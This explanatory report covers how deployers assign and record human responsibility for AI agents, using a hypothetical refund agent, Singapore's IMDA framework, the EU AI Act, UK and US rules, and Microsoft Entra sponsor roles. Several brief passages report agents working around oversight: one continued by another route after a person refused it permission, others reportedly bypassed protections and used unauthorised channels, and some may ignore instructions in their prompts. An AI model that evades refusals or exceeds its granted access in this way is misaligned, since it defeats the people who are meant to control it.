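# Assigning and documenting human responsibility for AI agent actions at deployment

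## What responsibility for an AI agent means

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and take actions over several steps, such as sending email or issuing payments. The organisation that deploys an agent, its deployer, has to decide which people are responsible for what the agent does and record that decision. The record may be a register that names each agent's owner, a log of who authorised the agent to act, or a signature given before the agent goes live. Organisations have long divided responsibility among staff and suppliers in similar ways. These methods are harder to apply to agents because agents choose many of their own steps and can act faster than people can monitor them.

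The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), acknowledges that there is no consensus on the definition of an agent. It instead lists common features: some independent planning, decision-making and action, over multiple steps, towards a goal that a user sets. It also distinguishes an agent's action-space, which is what its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy, which is how far it decides for itself how to reach the goal. An agent with a single payment tool has a small action-space but may still have a good deal of autonomy in using it.

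Suppose a retailer runs an agent that reads customers' complaints and issues refunds. The agent pays refunds of up to $200 on its own and sends larger ones to a person for approval. Ana built the agent, Ben approved its launch, and Chloe handles its approval requests. She gets 400 a day, which gives her 72 seconds for each over an eight-hour shift with no break. One afternoon, the agent requests approval for a $900 refund on a television that the customer never sent back. Chloe approves it, and the retailer loses the money.

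### Four meanings of "responsible"

Who is responsible for the $900 depends on what "responsible" means. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four senses, adapting a scheme from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

Causal responsibility is the broadest kind. Someone is causally responsible for an outcome if they were a cause of it, even if they weren't the main one. Porter and colleagues suggest testing whether the person's contribution was a necessary element of a set of conditions that together sufficed for the result. Chloe's click, Ben's approval of the launch, the customer's false claim and the agent's contribution all meet this test. Ana's design does too if it never compared claims with the warehouse's records of returned goods. An investigation starts with causal responsibility, but establishing it settles very little by itself.

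Responsibility can also mean a duty attached to a role, which exists before anything goes wrong. Ben has a duty not to launch an agent that nobody has tested, and Chloe has a duty to check what she approves. Porter and colleagues say such duties should be clearly stated, suited to the context, achievable with the support the person has, and compatible with the person's other duties. Chloe cannot investigate a refund thoroughly in 72 seconds, so a duty to do so is not achievable, even if her job description requires it.

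A person deserves blame for an outcome only if they caused it voluntarily, could have foreseen it, and also fell short of a moral duty or of the care that people owe one another. If the request looked sound and Chloe checked it as well as anyone could, she may have caused the loss without deserving blame for it.

Lastly, legal liability can mean punishment, but in a case like this it mostly means owing compensation. Under the law of negligence in common-law countries, a claimant has to show that the other party owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. Employers can also be liable for wrongs that their employees commit, which lawyers call vicarious liability. *What's my role?* (2024), on responsibility for AI in safety-critical systems, points out that a party can be responsible in this way without having causally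 contributed at all. This seems to conflict with Porter and colleagues' summary, which lists causation as a necessary condition of liability. The two are consistent only if the employee's part in causing the harm counts as the employer's. For a deployer, this means that the party who pays compensation and the person who deserves blame can easily be different.

An AI agent can cause outcomes and have tasks, but Porter and colleagues hold that it cannot have moral or legal duties, deserve blame or owe compensation. Their reasons are that no legal system treats AI systems as legal persons and that an AI system cannot choose to act otherwise. Philosophers give other reasons, such as a lack of consciousness or understanding. On any of these views, people or institutions must bear the duties and blame and owe any compensation.

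When an organisation assigns responsibility, the sense that matters most is the duty to see that something goes right, along with being open to praise or blame for it. Accountability is the obligation to explain and justify one's conduct to someone who can impose consequences. Someone could have responsibility without accountability if they were responsible for a launch but nobody ever asked them about it. Conversely, a director might have to explain refund losses to the board without having had any part in them. Writers use these terms differently. Porter and colleagues, for instance, use "moral accountability" to mean deserving blame.

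Felt responsibility, which neither term covers, is how responsible someone believes they are. It can differ from the responsibility a document assigns them. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), participants all had the same job of overseeing a simulated drone, but those with only one available action felt less responsible for a crash than those with a choice. Similarly, Chloe may be listed in the register as the approver of every large refund and still think of the decisions as the agent's.

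### Knowledge and control

Most philosophers set two conditions on moral responsibility, control and knowledge, and AI agents weaken both. In Porter and colleagues' version, a person has control if they could practically have chosen not to be a cause of the outcome, and knowledge if they were not acting in ignorance and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences.

Ana, Ben and Chloe each have limited knowledge of what the agent will do. Ana gave the agent instructions and tools rather than a rule for every kind of complaint, and it works out the steps. Porter and colleagues call such systems under-specified, since they reach goals without an explicit set of instructions for doing so, and their outputs are harder to predict than those of ordinary software. Ben knew how the agent performed in tests, which cover only the cases somebody thought to include. Chloe knows what the approval request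 shows her, which may be less than it seems. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, found that approval prompts for coding agents typically displayed a command but not its effects on the user's files. A person who approved a routine-looking line could therefore be authorising whatever code a script contained.

Agents are harder to control because they act quickly and in large volumes. IMDA warns that agents can act before any oversight mechanism detects an unauthorised action. Oversight here means monitoring an agent after it goes live and checking, correcting or stopping what it does. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a person intervenes on every action, the deployer loses the autonomy it wanted the agent for, and if a person reviews only overall patterns, some harms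 become visible only after they have happened. Refusing permission may not stop an agent either. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) turned down several permission requests, watched the agent carry on by another route, and could not tell whether it still respected the limit. A single interview cannot show how common this is, but it does show that a person can refuse a request and still not control the outcome.

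*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) takes up Fraser and Suzor's argument that coherent accountability requires the responsible party to have knowledge and control at the same time. At the retailer, knowledge and control are split between different people. Ana understands the agent best but isn't involved in individual refunds. Chloe can stop a refund only if it exceeds $200, and she knows little about why the agent proposed it.

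### Levels of human involvement

The deployer partly decides how much control people keep over an agent. IMDA's framework describes four levels of human involvement, and the right-hand column of the table below applies them to the hypothetical refund agent.

| Level | What the person does | For refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Reviews and approves every action | Chloe approves each record search, message and payment |
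| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps, and can pause the agent or take over at any time | Chloe approves every refund and can take over a case midway |
| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps or failures | Chloe approves refunds above $200 |
| Agent operates, human observes | Approves nothing, though someone may audit the actions later | Someone reads the list of refunds after the agent has paid them |

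The retailer's agent belongs at the third level, which IMDA illustrates with a payment above a predefined amount. But nobody approves a $150 refund, so for that action the people at the retailer are in effect observers. A single label for the whole agent hides this difference. Asking what a person could have done about each kind of action, and when, is more informative.

The levels also describe a design, and people may not behave as the design assumes. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output or actions without adequate checking. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), research in aviation and in monitoring tasks found that people overlooked problems the system failed to flag and followed its advice when it was wrong. The evidence on automation bias with AI includes research on medical diagnosis. The size and persistence of the bias appear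 to vary with the task, the interface and accountability, so making someone answerable might change how carefully they check.

IMDA adds that people are especially likely to over-trust a system that has performed reliably. That is hard to resist in Chloe's job because, if 99 in every 100 requests are sound, she sees about four bad ones a day and would be right 99% of the time if she approved everything.

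A person can also approve too readily without trusting the system. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving as plausibly as growing trust. The AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both named approval fatigue, in which users grow used to confirmation prompts and stop scrutinising what they approve, as a core vulnerability in submissions to a US government consultation, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). In the file-mishandling study, user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports, and 80 of those reports involved automatic approval, which some users had switched on to escape hundreds of prompts in a session. These figures come from cases that had already gone wrong, so they don't show how common the problem is among users in general, but they suggest that adding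 approval requests can reduce a person's real control.

### The responsibility gap

If nobody has enough knowledge and control, perhaps nobody is responsible. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gave this worry its standard form long before today's agents existed.

Matthias starts with ordinary machines. A manual sets out what the machine will do in normal use, which passes control from the manufacturer to the operator. An operator who then switches the machine on accepts responsibility for the results, unless it departs from its specification, in which case the manufacturer is responsible. This arrangement fails for machines that learn in service, because their behaviour depends on what they meet after they leave the factory, and no manual can list it in advance. Errors are also part of how they learn. Matthias imagines a self-adjusting lift that strands an executive on the 34th floor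 for half an hour, at great cost to the business. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and the building's owner did nothing wrong. Matthias argues that close supervision would not solve the problem, since some machines are too fast or know more than their operators, and if an expert could check every output, the machine would not be needed. Matthias therefore concludes that holding anyone responsible would be unjust.

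The argument applies even if an agent does not learn while in use, because under-specification already puts Ana in much the same position as the lift's manufacturer. But it does not apply equally to all four senses of responsibility. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, and when they are separated, the gap looks widest for blame. A duty to test the agent before launch does not depend on predicting each refund, and vicarious liability can make an employer pay even when it is not at fault.

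The most common reply is that somebody chose to deploy the system and remains responsible for that choice. Matthias accepts a small part of this, conceding in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, but treats this as a separate point and argues that society cannot do without learning machines. That premise has some force for planetary exploration, or for cancer diagnosis in places with no pathologist. It has hardly any for the retailer, because staff could pay refunds themselves and Ben could have refused to deploy the agent.

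It is harder to say what the choice commits Ben to. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* considers the reply that the AI is simply the means people chose, and objects that legal responsibility for agents and machines is not absolute but depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions people took against them. Whether a harm was foreseeable depends largely on how it is described. It is entirely foreseeable that a refund agent will sometimes pay a dishonest customer, but probably not that a particular series of steps will lead it to accept a claim about one missing television. The reply works best when applied to kinds of harm, because a person approving a launch can think about those beforehand.

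Baum and colleagues build on this by arguing that someone whose role obliges them to guard against a kind of harm can take precautions before the agent acts, and that doing so already responds to the reasons against that harm. The philosopher David Shoemaker has objected that a person cannot answer for a harm they had no chance to foresee in the situation. Baum and colleagues, following an argument by their co-author Maximilian Kiener, reply that the earlier chance to take precautions is enough. So the person who deploys the agent must answer for the harm even if they did everything their role required. If nobody can properly oversee a system, the same obligation requires the deployer to postpone deployment.

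In this account, to answer for something means to give reasons. The person may justify what they did, or concede that something was wrong and offer an excuse, and blame is appropriate only if they can do neither. The account therefore closes the gap for accountability but accepts that sometimes nobody deserves blame. A defender of Matthias could fairly call that a concession, but it seems the right one, because someone who did nothing blameworthy can still owe a customer or a shareholder an explanation. The account leaves open who must pay compensation. One person's answerability doesn't reduce another's, so the deployer and the company that supplied the agent can each owe a full explanation of the same loss.

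However, Baum and colleagues limit their argument to a single person supervising an agent. They say it needs further work before it can apply to several people who share oversight or to a deployer that is an institution. The retailer is an institution, and Ana, Ben and Chloe share the oversight. The argument gives good reason to think that somebody owes an account of the $900, but it does not include rules for dividing that obligation among the three employees and the retailer.

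## How laws and guidelines divide responsibility before deployment

Regulators have begun to write rules for dividing responsibility. Singapore has a voluntary framework specifically for agents. The EU and the UK have binding laws drafted with other systems in mind, so deployers have to work out how they apply to software that chooses its own steps.

### Singapore's division of duties

Singapore launched its framework in January 2026. The digital ministry's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, described human accountability mainly as a matter of setting checkpoints where a person must approve what the agent does. Version 1.5, which IMDA published in May and updated in June, also illustrates how a deployer might divide duties among four groups of staff:

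- Leaders, from the board to heads of department, set the goals for using agents. They decide which uses to permit, what data agents may reach and how staff should escalate problems.
- Product teams design and build the agent, test it before launch and monitor it afterwards. They also teach users how to use it responsibly.
- Cybersecurity teams set minimum security standards and regularly test agents by attacking them.
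- Users attend training, follow the usage policies and report faults promptly.

At the retailer, Ana belongs to the product team. Chloe is a user, because IMDA's guidance on users also covers people who oversee agents. Ben is harder to place, because none of the four groups is assigned to decide that a particular agent is ready to go live. Leaders choose the permitted uses, and product teams do the testing. IMDA also tells organisations to judge whether they can accept the risk that remains after safeguards, but does not say who should decide.

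One of IMDA's case studies fills this gap. PwC Singapore, a professional services firm, uses three coordinated agents to draft sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" confirms that the system meets a real business need. The owner also remains accountable for its responsible use, including ensuring suitable human oversight. A technology risk team advises on controls. The team that built the system watches for changes to the underlying model, and subject specialists check and approve each draft before anyone relies on it.

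If Ben were the use case owner for refunds, Chloe's 72 seconds per request would be his problem as well as hers, which is a real improvement on the four-group scheme. But PwC's agents produce drafts that wait for a reviewer, while most of the retailer's refunds go out without review. The case study also includes no results on how well the arrangement works.

IMDA also gives customers some responsibility. A deployer should tell customers that they are dealing with an agent, what it may do and which people to contact if it malfunctions. The deployer should also tell them their own responsibilities, such as double-checking all the information the agent provides. Customers can check a delivery date against an order but can't easily check whether an agent has applied the refund policy correctly, so a deployer may be relying on checks that customers cannot do.

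### Suppliers

Many deployers buy agents or assemble them from other companies' parts. IMDA's list of the parties involved includes AI model developers, providers of platforms, tools and finished applications, the deployer, and its users. One company can hold several of these roles. For example, a retailer that builds its own agent is both the system's provider and its deployer.

IMDA advises deployers to divide obligations clearly in their contracts, particularly on security, performance guarantees and data protection. If a contract leaves gaps, the deployer should reconsider whether the deployment still fits the risk it is willing to take. The deployer remains accountable either way. The retailer may recover its money under a clause that makes the supplier pay for faulty refunds, but someone at the retailer must still have checked that the agent was fit to issue them.

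A contract is also little help to a deployer that cannot see what the agent is doing. IMDA therefore recommends asking suppliers to disclose the agent's capabilities and how it handles data, and to provide technical features such as a separate identity for each agent and logs of the tools it calls. A deployer that cannot get these should look for an alternative or give the agent less to do. The pharmaceutical company MSD, for example, confines agents that come with bought-in software to that software's own environment by default, because the agents' makers may not have tested actions across platforms. Restricting the agent suits a deployer with little bargaining power because it does not depend on the supplier's cooperation.

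### Checkpoints for high-stakes and irreversible actions

IMDA recommends that a person approve high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, such as an agent choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Its examples of irreversible actions include permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. Users can add their own limits.

Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2026), was stricter in a written answer to Parliament on 6 May, saying that organisations should not allow high-stakes or irreversible actions without human review. Read literally, this would stop the retailer's agent from paying a $5 refund or emailing an apology by itself. Yet IMDA's description of human involvement includes agents that need approval only for payments above a set amount. IMDA's guidance on assessing risk supports a more workable reading, in which reversibility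 is one of several factors, along with others such as the tolerance for error and the sensitivity of the data. IMDA gives no formula for weighing these factors, so the deployer has to choose the threshold and should be able to defend it.

Before the business software company Dayos deployed an agent to handle internal IT requests, for example, it decided how much the agent could do alone. It scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60% of requests, including password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

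The Dayos scheme is useful because it includes the option of giving the agent no role. However, its first tier includes access requests, on the grounds that every action in that tier is reversible. Whether an action is reversible depends on its consequences as well as on the setting the agent changed. An engineer can withdraw access that the agent should not have granted, but cannot undo what somebody read in the meantime.

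IMDA also advises that approval requests be short and make the risk clear. For high-risk actions, the deployer can require the reviewer to write a justification before approving or refusing. If no reviewer is reachable, the system should refuse the action by default. IMDA prefers controls built into the system to instructions in the agent's prompt, which the agent may bypass or "forget". It also recommends that deployers audit whether reviewers are still scrutinising requests.

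None of this is binding. Sylvia Lim, the member of Parliament whose question prompted MDDI's answer, had asked what would trigger a move from a voluntary code to enforceable standards in high-risk sectors. MDDI did not name a trigger, but said it would keep monitoring deployments with sector regulators and adjust the framework as necessary.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, is binding, but its main duties on human oversight apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include AI used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. The Act has no separate category for agents. The refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, but an agent that ranked the retailer's job applicants generally would.

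The Act divides oversight between two parties. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

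Article 26 then requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If Chloe reviewed job applications instead of refunds, being able to reject individual recommendations would not give her enough authority while only Ana could halt the agent. Article 26 does not mention time, but a reviewer with 72 seconds for each case could reasonably argue that the deployer had not provided the necessary support.

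The Act does not generally require a single overseer. For remote biometric identification systems, Article 14 requires at least two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

Article 26 does not expressly require the deployer to record the overseers' names, but a deployer without such a record would struggle to prove that it had assigned anyone. Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, so far as they control them. Article 27 also requires public bodies and some private deployers to describe their oversight measures in an assessment of the system's effects on fundamental rights. Breaches of Article 26 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For most companies, the higher of the two is the limit.

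A company that deploys a general-purpose agent can become its provider in law. Under Article 25, a company that changes the purpose of an existing system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. An employer that bought a general office agent and used it to rank job applicants could therefore become responsible for the Article 14 design requirements, even if it knows little about how the agent works.

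The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026 for the purposes in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In May 2026, negotiators for the Council and the European Parliament agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the Annex III purposes and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Under that timetable, an employer with a recruitment agent has about a year left to decide who will oversee it.

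### Senior managers in UK finance

UK financial regulation ties responsibility to named individuals much more closely. The rules followed the 2008 banking crisis. *Changing Banking for Good* (Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, 2013) concluded that top bankers had dodged accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions.

Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, a regulator must approve a person before they take up a designated senior role. The firm's application includes a statement of responsibilities, which lists the parts of the business the person will manage. The firm must revise the statement when those responsibilities change significantly. Banks and the largest firms of other kinds also keep a map of how the responsibilities fit together, to make gaps easier to find.

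If the firm breaks a regulatory requirement, the regulator can take action against the senior manager responsible for that area. The regulator must show that the manager failed to take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably have taken. This standard suits AI agents fairly well, because a manager can take reasonable precautions against kinds of harm without predicting everything an agent will do.

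The regime has no dedicated role for AI. The Financial Conduct Authority (2024) explained in its *AI Update* that in banks, insurers and the largest other firms, the chief operations function is responsible for technology systems and the chief risk function for the firm's overall risk controls. If a bank ran the refund agent, at least two senior managers could therefore share responsibility for it, and a third might run the customer service department.

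These managers would probably sit several levels above Chloe. The statement of responsibilities identifies who must organise oversight properly, but leaves the firm to decide who watches a particular agent day to day.

### US federal agencies

Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, covers US federal agencies' own use of AI, except in national security systems. Each agency must have a Chief AI Officer, and the larger agencies must also have an AI governance board. Agencies publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses.

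The strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment. The assessment covers the system's purpose, data and likely effects, and includes an independent review and a formal acceptance of the risk. The agency must also train the system's operators, arrange suitable human oversight and give those affected a way to appeal. The Chief AI Officer can waive a requirement for a particular system, but only after determining in writing that meeting it would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations.

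The memorandum is binding on agencies and produces a more complete written record than Article 26 of the EU Act. A Chief AI Officer who waives a safeguard must give reasons, so the officer can be held accountable for the decision.

The definition of "high-impact" is hard to apply to agents, however. Suppose an agent gathers the evidence in a benefits claim, leaves out a medical report, and passes the file to an official who refuses the claim. The official made the decision, but relied on the evidence the agent had selected. An agency that looked only at the official's decision might wrongly conclude that the agent did not need the extra safeguards.

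### The UK Information Commissioner on agents

UK data protection law applies whenever an organisation uses an agent to handle personal data, as the retailer does with every complaint. The law mostly places duties on organisations. A controller decides why and how to use the data and must be able to show that it complies. A processor handles data on the controller's behalf, under a written contract.

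The retailer would normally be the controller, but agents can make these roles hard to settle. SCL's *When AI Acts* points out that different organisations may contribute the model, the software that coordinates it, the tools and the data. Deployers may therefore need to revisit their agreements, even if one already covers the underlying model.

The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), commented specifically on AI agents on 8 October 2026. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that the ICO had contacted OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments, in some of which agents had reportedly bypassed protections and used unauthorised channels. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that the autonomy of agents was "not an excuse for poor compliance".

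Under that statement, an organisation cannot escape its existing duties by pointing out that an agent chose the steps. The statement does not settle which organisation holds those duties when several supplied the agent, and the ICO has been gathering evidence on that question. Its six-week call for evidence covered six themes, including logging and who counts as a controller (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). The call's 30 questions dealt with records such as tamper-evident logs and six-part agent identifiers (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*). The call sought evidence on these topics and did not create new legal requirements.

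The ICO is developing a statutory code on AI and automated decisions that will have implications for agents, so firmer rules may follow. Until then, it is applying existing law. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on AI in online advertising, begins its account of existing expectations with the need to demonstrate accountability and also covers assurance across the supply chain.

### One named person or shared responsibility

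These rules reflect a disagreement about whether one person should answer for an agent or whether developers, deployers and users should share responsibility for it.

The main argument for making one person responsible is that, when nobody in particular is, each person can assume that someone else is doing the checking. Ana can assume that Ben checked the limits on refunds, and Ben can assume that Chloe will catch the mistakes. A single owner has no colleague to rely on in this way, and customers and investigators know whom to ask. For this reason, UK financial regulators discourage firms from splitting the responsibilities they prescribe, and generally expect one senior manager to hold each one. When two people do share one, as in a job share, each is responsible for all of it.

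Those who favour sharing responsibility can reply that no single person has enough knowledge and control. Ben cannot inspect the supplier's model or stop the supplier from changing it. If the retailer names Ben alone, it may have chosen in advance whom to blame, while the supplier and Ben's managers have less reason to take care. The EU Act avoids this by giving the provider and the deployer separate duties, and IMDA similarly divides responsibility among teams inside the deployer.

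The two positions are partly compatible, because much of the argument for making one person responsible concerns who must explain what happened, while much of the argument for sharing responsibility concerns who does the work. PwC Singapore does both, giving the use case owner overall accountability and other teams specific duties. This is consistent with Baum and colleagues' view that one person's obligation to answer for a harm does not reduce anyone else's.

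People still disagree about how much power the named person needs. An owner who can pause the agent, hire more reviewers and demand information from the supplier can reasonably answer for the whole arrangement. If Ben can do none of these things, the retailer should name someone more senior or give Ben that authority. Adding more names would not help if none of those people could stop the agent either.

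The table compares what each set of rules requires before deployment or soon after it.

| Rules | Who is responsible | For what | What they must record | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's agent framework | The deployer, with suggested duties for leaders, product teams, security teams and users | Permitted uses, testing, security, and approval of high-stakes or irreversible actions | Delegations of authority, agent identities, logs and terms with suppliers | No |
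| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The provider for design; the deployer for assigning competent people with authority | Effective oversight of high-risk systems | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months; some deployers also describe their oversight measures | Yes, with the main duties postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 under the May 2026 agreement |
| UK senior managers regime | Named senior managers in financial firms | Reasonable steps to prevent breaches in their area | A statement of responsibilities for each manager; banks and the largest other firms also keep a map | Yes |
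| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies, including their Chief AI Officers | Testing, assessment and oversight of high-impact AI | An inventory of uses, impact assessments and written reasons for waivers | Yes, for federal agencies |
| UK data protection law | Controllers and processors, which are usually organisations | Lawful handling of personal data | Evidence of compliance and contracts with processors | Yes, and the ICO is developing a statutory code on AI |

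## Naming an owner for each agent and recording whose authority it uses

However a deployer divides responsibility, it needs a record of the result. A register lists the organisation's agents and the people who answer for each one. A delegation record shows who gave an agent authority to act, for what, within which limits and until when. After the $900 refund, an investigator would use the register to find who was responsible for the refund agent, and the delegation record to find whose authority the agent had used.

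### A register of agents

Many organisations manage their employees' accounts and permissions with Microsoft Entra. Its Agent ID service, now generally available, gives each agent its own identity. The agent uses this identity to sign in to other systems, and administrators use it to control what the agent can access. Developers create identities from a blueprint, a template that sets how a group of similar agents sign in and which controls apply to them. The retailer could use one blueprint to create a refund agent for each country it sells in, then switch off the French agent without affecting the others.

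Microsoft is moving its lists of agents into Agent 365, a tool for managing agents across an organisation. According to Microsoft, its register includes agents that customers build on Microsoft platforms, agents from partner companies and any others that the customer registers. So it will probably not include a home-made agent that an employee runs on a laptop without telling anyone.

Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents with little programming, registers them automatically. KBY Technologies' *Copilot Studio Entra Agent ID* reported in November 2026 that every new agent gets an Agent ID and that customers cannot opt out. The software consultancy Simform points out that this happens as soon as someone creates the agent, so even an unpublished draft has an entry. An entry is therefore not evidence that anyone decided to deploy the agent.

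### Owners, sponsors and managers

In ordinary use, an agent's named owner is the person the organisation lists as responsible for it. In Microsoft Entra, however, an "owner" is a technical administrator, and the person accountable for the agent's purpose is its "sponsor". The table sets out the roles as Microsoft describes them.

| Role | Who can hold it | What they answer for | What they can do | Must an agent have one? |
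|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | People or other software, but not groups | Set-up, credentials and configuration | Change settings, add owners and sponsors, and disable, restore or permanently delete the agent | No |
| Sponsor | People or certain kinds of group | The agent's purpose, whether the organisation still needs it and what access it should have | Request access for the agent, change its sponsors, disable it, or delete it in a way that others can undo | Yes |
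| Manager | One person | The agent's place in the organisation's hierarchy | Request access for the agent's user account | No |

The manager role applies only to agents with a user account, an extra account that lets an agent use services designed for people. A manager cannot change or delete the agent.

At the retailer, Ana is the agent's natural owner and Ben is its natural sponsor. Ben would decide whether the retailer still needs the agent and justify its access to the payments system. During a security incident, Ben might also have to judge whether the agent's behaviour was expected. Separating the roles makes sense because Ben can do this without holding the agent's credentials, and Ana does not have to decide alone whether the agent should exist.

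A sponsor can stop an agent but cannot restart it. Microsoft's documentation was once inconsistent about this, but a revision listed in *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a running list of changes to that documentation, resolved the inconsistency. Ben could therefore shut down a faulty refund agent immediately, without finding Ana. But if the problem is that Chloe gets 400 requests a day, the sponsor role only lets Ben turn the agent off. Any authority to hire more reviewers or change Chloe's duties has to come from his job at the retailer.

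Requiring every agent to have a sponsor also does not guarantee that one person answers for it. Microsoft allows an agent up to 100 sponsors, including up to five groups, and every member of a sponsoring group has a sponsor's rights. Groups are useful when people go on holiday, but they bring back the problem that each person can assume someone else is watching the agent.

### Becoming a sponsor without agreeing to it

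Microsoft's *Assign Sponsors and Owners to Agent Identities* says an agent needs a sponsor from the start, because otherwise nobody is accountable if it accumulates too many permissions, behaves oddly during a security incident or needs suspending. When a person creates an agent through an application, Entra makes that person the sponsor unless they choose someone else. Agent ID administrators are exempt from this default so that they do not end up answering for every agent they set up. When software creates an agent with no user involved, the software has to specify the sponsor.

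Suppose Ana creates the refund agent and leaves the sponsor field empty. The register then lists her as accountable for the agent's purpose, and Ben's later approval of the launch does not change that. Microsoft notes that creators often sponsor unpublished agents, while the sponsors of published agents typically come from the teams that use them. But Entra requires a sponsor at creation, so someone has to remember to replace Ana at launch.

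This default now affects more people because, from November 2026, ordinary users can create blueprints unless an administrator turns the setting off (Topedia Blog, *Control who can create agent blueprints in Microsoft Entra*, 2026). Blueprints need sponsors too, so an employee who is only trying out the service may become a sponsor.

An administrator or an existing owner can also make someone an agent's owner or sponsor. In the procedure in Microsoft's *Add and manage owners and sponsors for agent identities and blueprints*, they select the person on the agent's page and click "Add", and there is no step at which that person accepts. Microsoft also allows groups to be sponsors, including groups whose membership Entra updates by rule, for example from people's job titles. A promotion could therefore make someone a sponsor of a dozen agents without anyone choosing them for it.

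The requirement is still worth having because it gives an investigator somebody to call, and a person who becomes sponsor by creating an agent at least knows that the agent exists. Microsoft could also reasonably argue that if sponsors had to accept the role first, nobody would answer for a new agent until someone did. But the register can look complete even if nobody in it feels responsible. A sponsor who does not know about the role cannot carry out its duties and would be hard to blame for neglecting them.

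A deployer can close much of this gap itself by treating any sponsor Entra assigned by default as temporary and refusing to let the agent go live until a suitable person has accepted the role. That acceptance would be an acknowledgment step, and the deployer would need to keep a record of it with the register entry.

### When a sponsor leaves

An agent becomes orphaned when no one is left who is responsible for it. Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about how well Entra prevents this. *Assign Sponsors and Owners to Agent Identities* says that sponsorship passes automatically to the sponsor's manager when the sponsor leaves. But Microsoft's instructions for administrators list the transfer as a task they can include in a workflow for employees who leave or change jobs. Microsoft has also released templates for such workflows, which would be less necessary if the transfer always happened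 without them.

According to Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios*, Entra transfers an agent's sponsorship automatically, but without the workflows it doesn't notify anyone. The agent then keeps its permissions even though "no human actively knows they are now responsible".

In an example from Simform, a finance manager builds an agent in March to reconcile accounts and resigns in September. If nobody has set up the workflow, or if the finance manager's own manager has already left and the manager field is blank, the agent keeps running under a former employee's name. Simform sells help with this kind of problem, so it has an interest in finding gaps, but its reading matches Microsoft's step-by-step instructions. A cautious deployer would set up the workflow and test it rather than rely on an automatic transfer.

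If Ben left the retailer, the register might still list him, or it might list his manager, who may never have heard of the refund agent. Listing the manager looks better but could be harder to correct. Software can find sponsors whose accounts are no longer active, and the inventory fields in Rencore's governance product include counts of deactivated owners and sponsors. But the register doesn't show whether a current employee checks the agent every week or doesn't know about it.

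The workflows reduce this risk by emailing the manager and any other sponsors about the change. Microsoft describes the result as notification and "human acknowledgment", but the tasks only send emails and transfer the role, with no step for the manager to accept it. An email is evidence that Entra notified Ben's manager, but not that the manager read it.

### Periodic reconfirmation

Regular reconfirmation could catch some of these failures. In May 2026, staff at Microsoft (2026) told customers that they could require sponsors or owners to confirm periodically that their agents were still needed, owned and safe to use, but customers had to run these reviews by hand. Microsoft has since introduced lifecycle policies, which *Microsoft Entra Agent ID* lists as a preview feature. Administrators can use them to require periodic reconfirmation and a minimum number of sponsors for each agent. The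 policies also provide for notifications, a grace period and enforcement if nobody fixes the problem.

Bradley (2026) notes in *Microsoft offers free clean-up for inactive Agent IDs* that these policies are in preview without a service guarantee, and that Microsoft does not recommend them for production use. Bradley still advises customers to turn on one free policy, which notifies an agent's owners and sponsors after 60 days without activity, disables the agent after 90 and deletes it after 455. Customers cannot change these periods, but they can exempt an agent that runs only once a year.

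The free policy also allows a fallback address, such as a shared mailbox, for agents with no owner or sponsor. This option suggests that an agent can end up with neither, despite the requirement at creation.

Inactivity is a good sign that a draft has been abandoned, but it doesn't reliably identify orphaned agents. The refund agent handles complaints every day, so it would never reach 60 idle days even if everyone who understood it had left. Reconfirmation suits that case better because it requires a person to respond.

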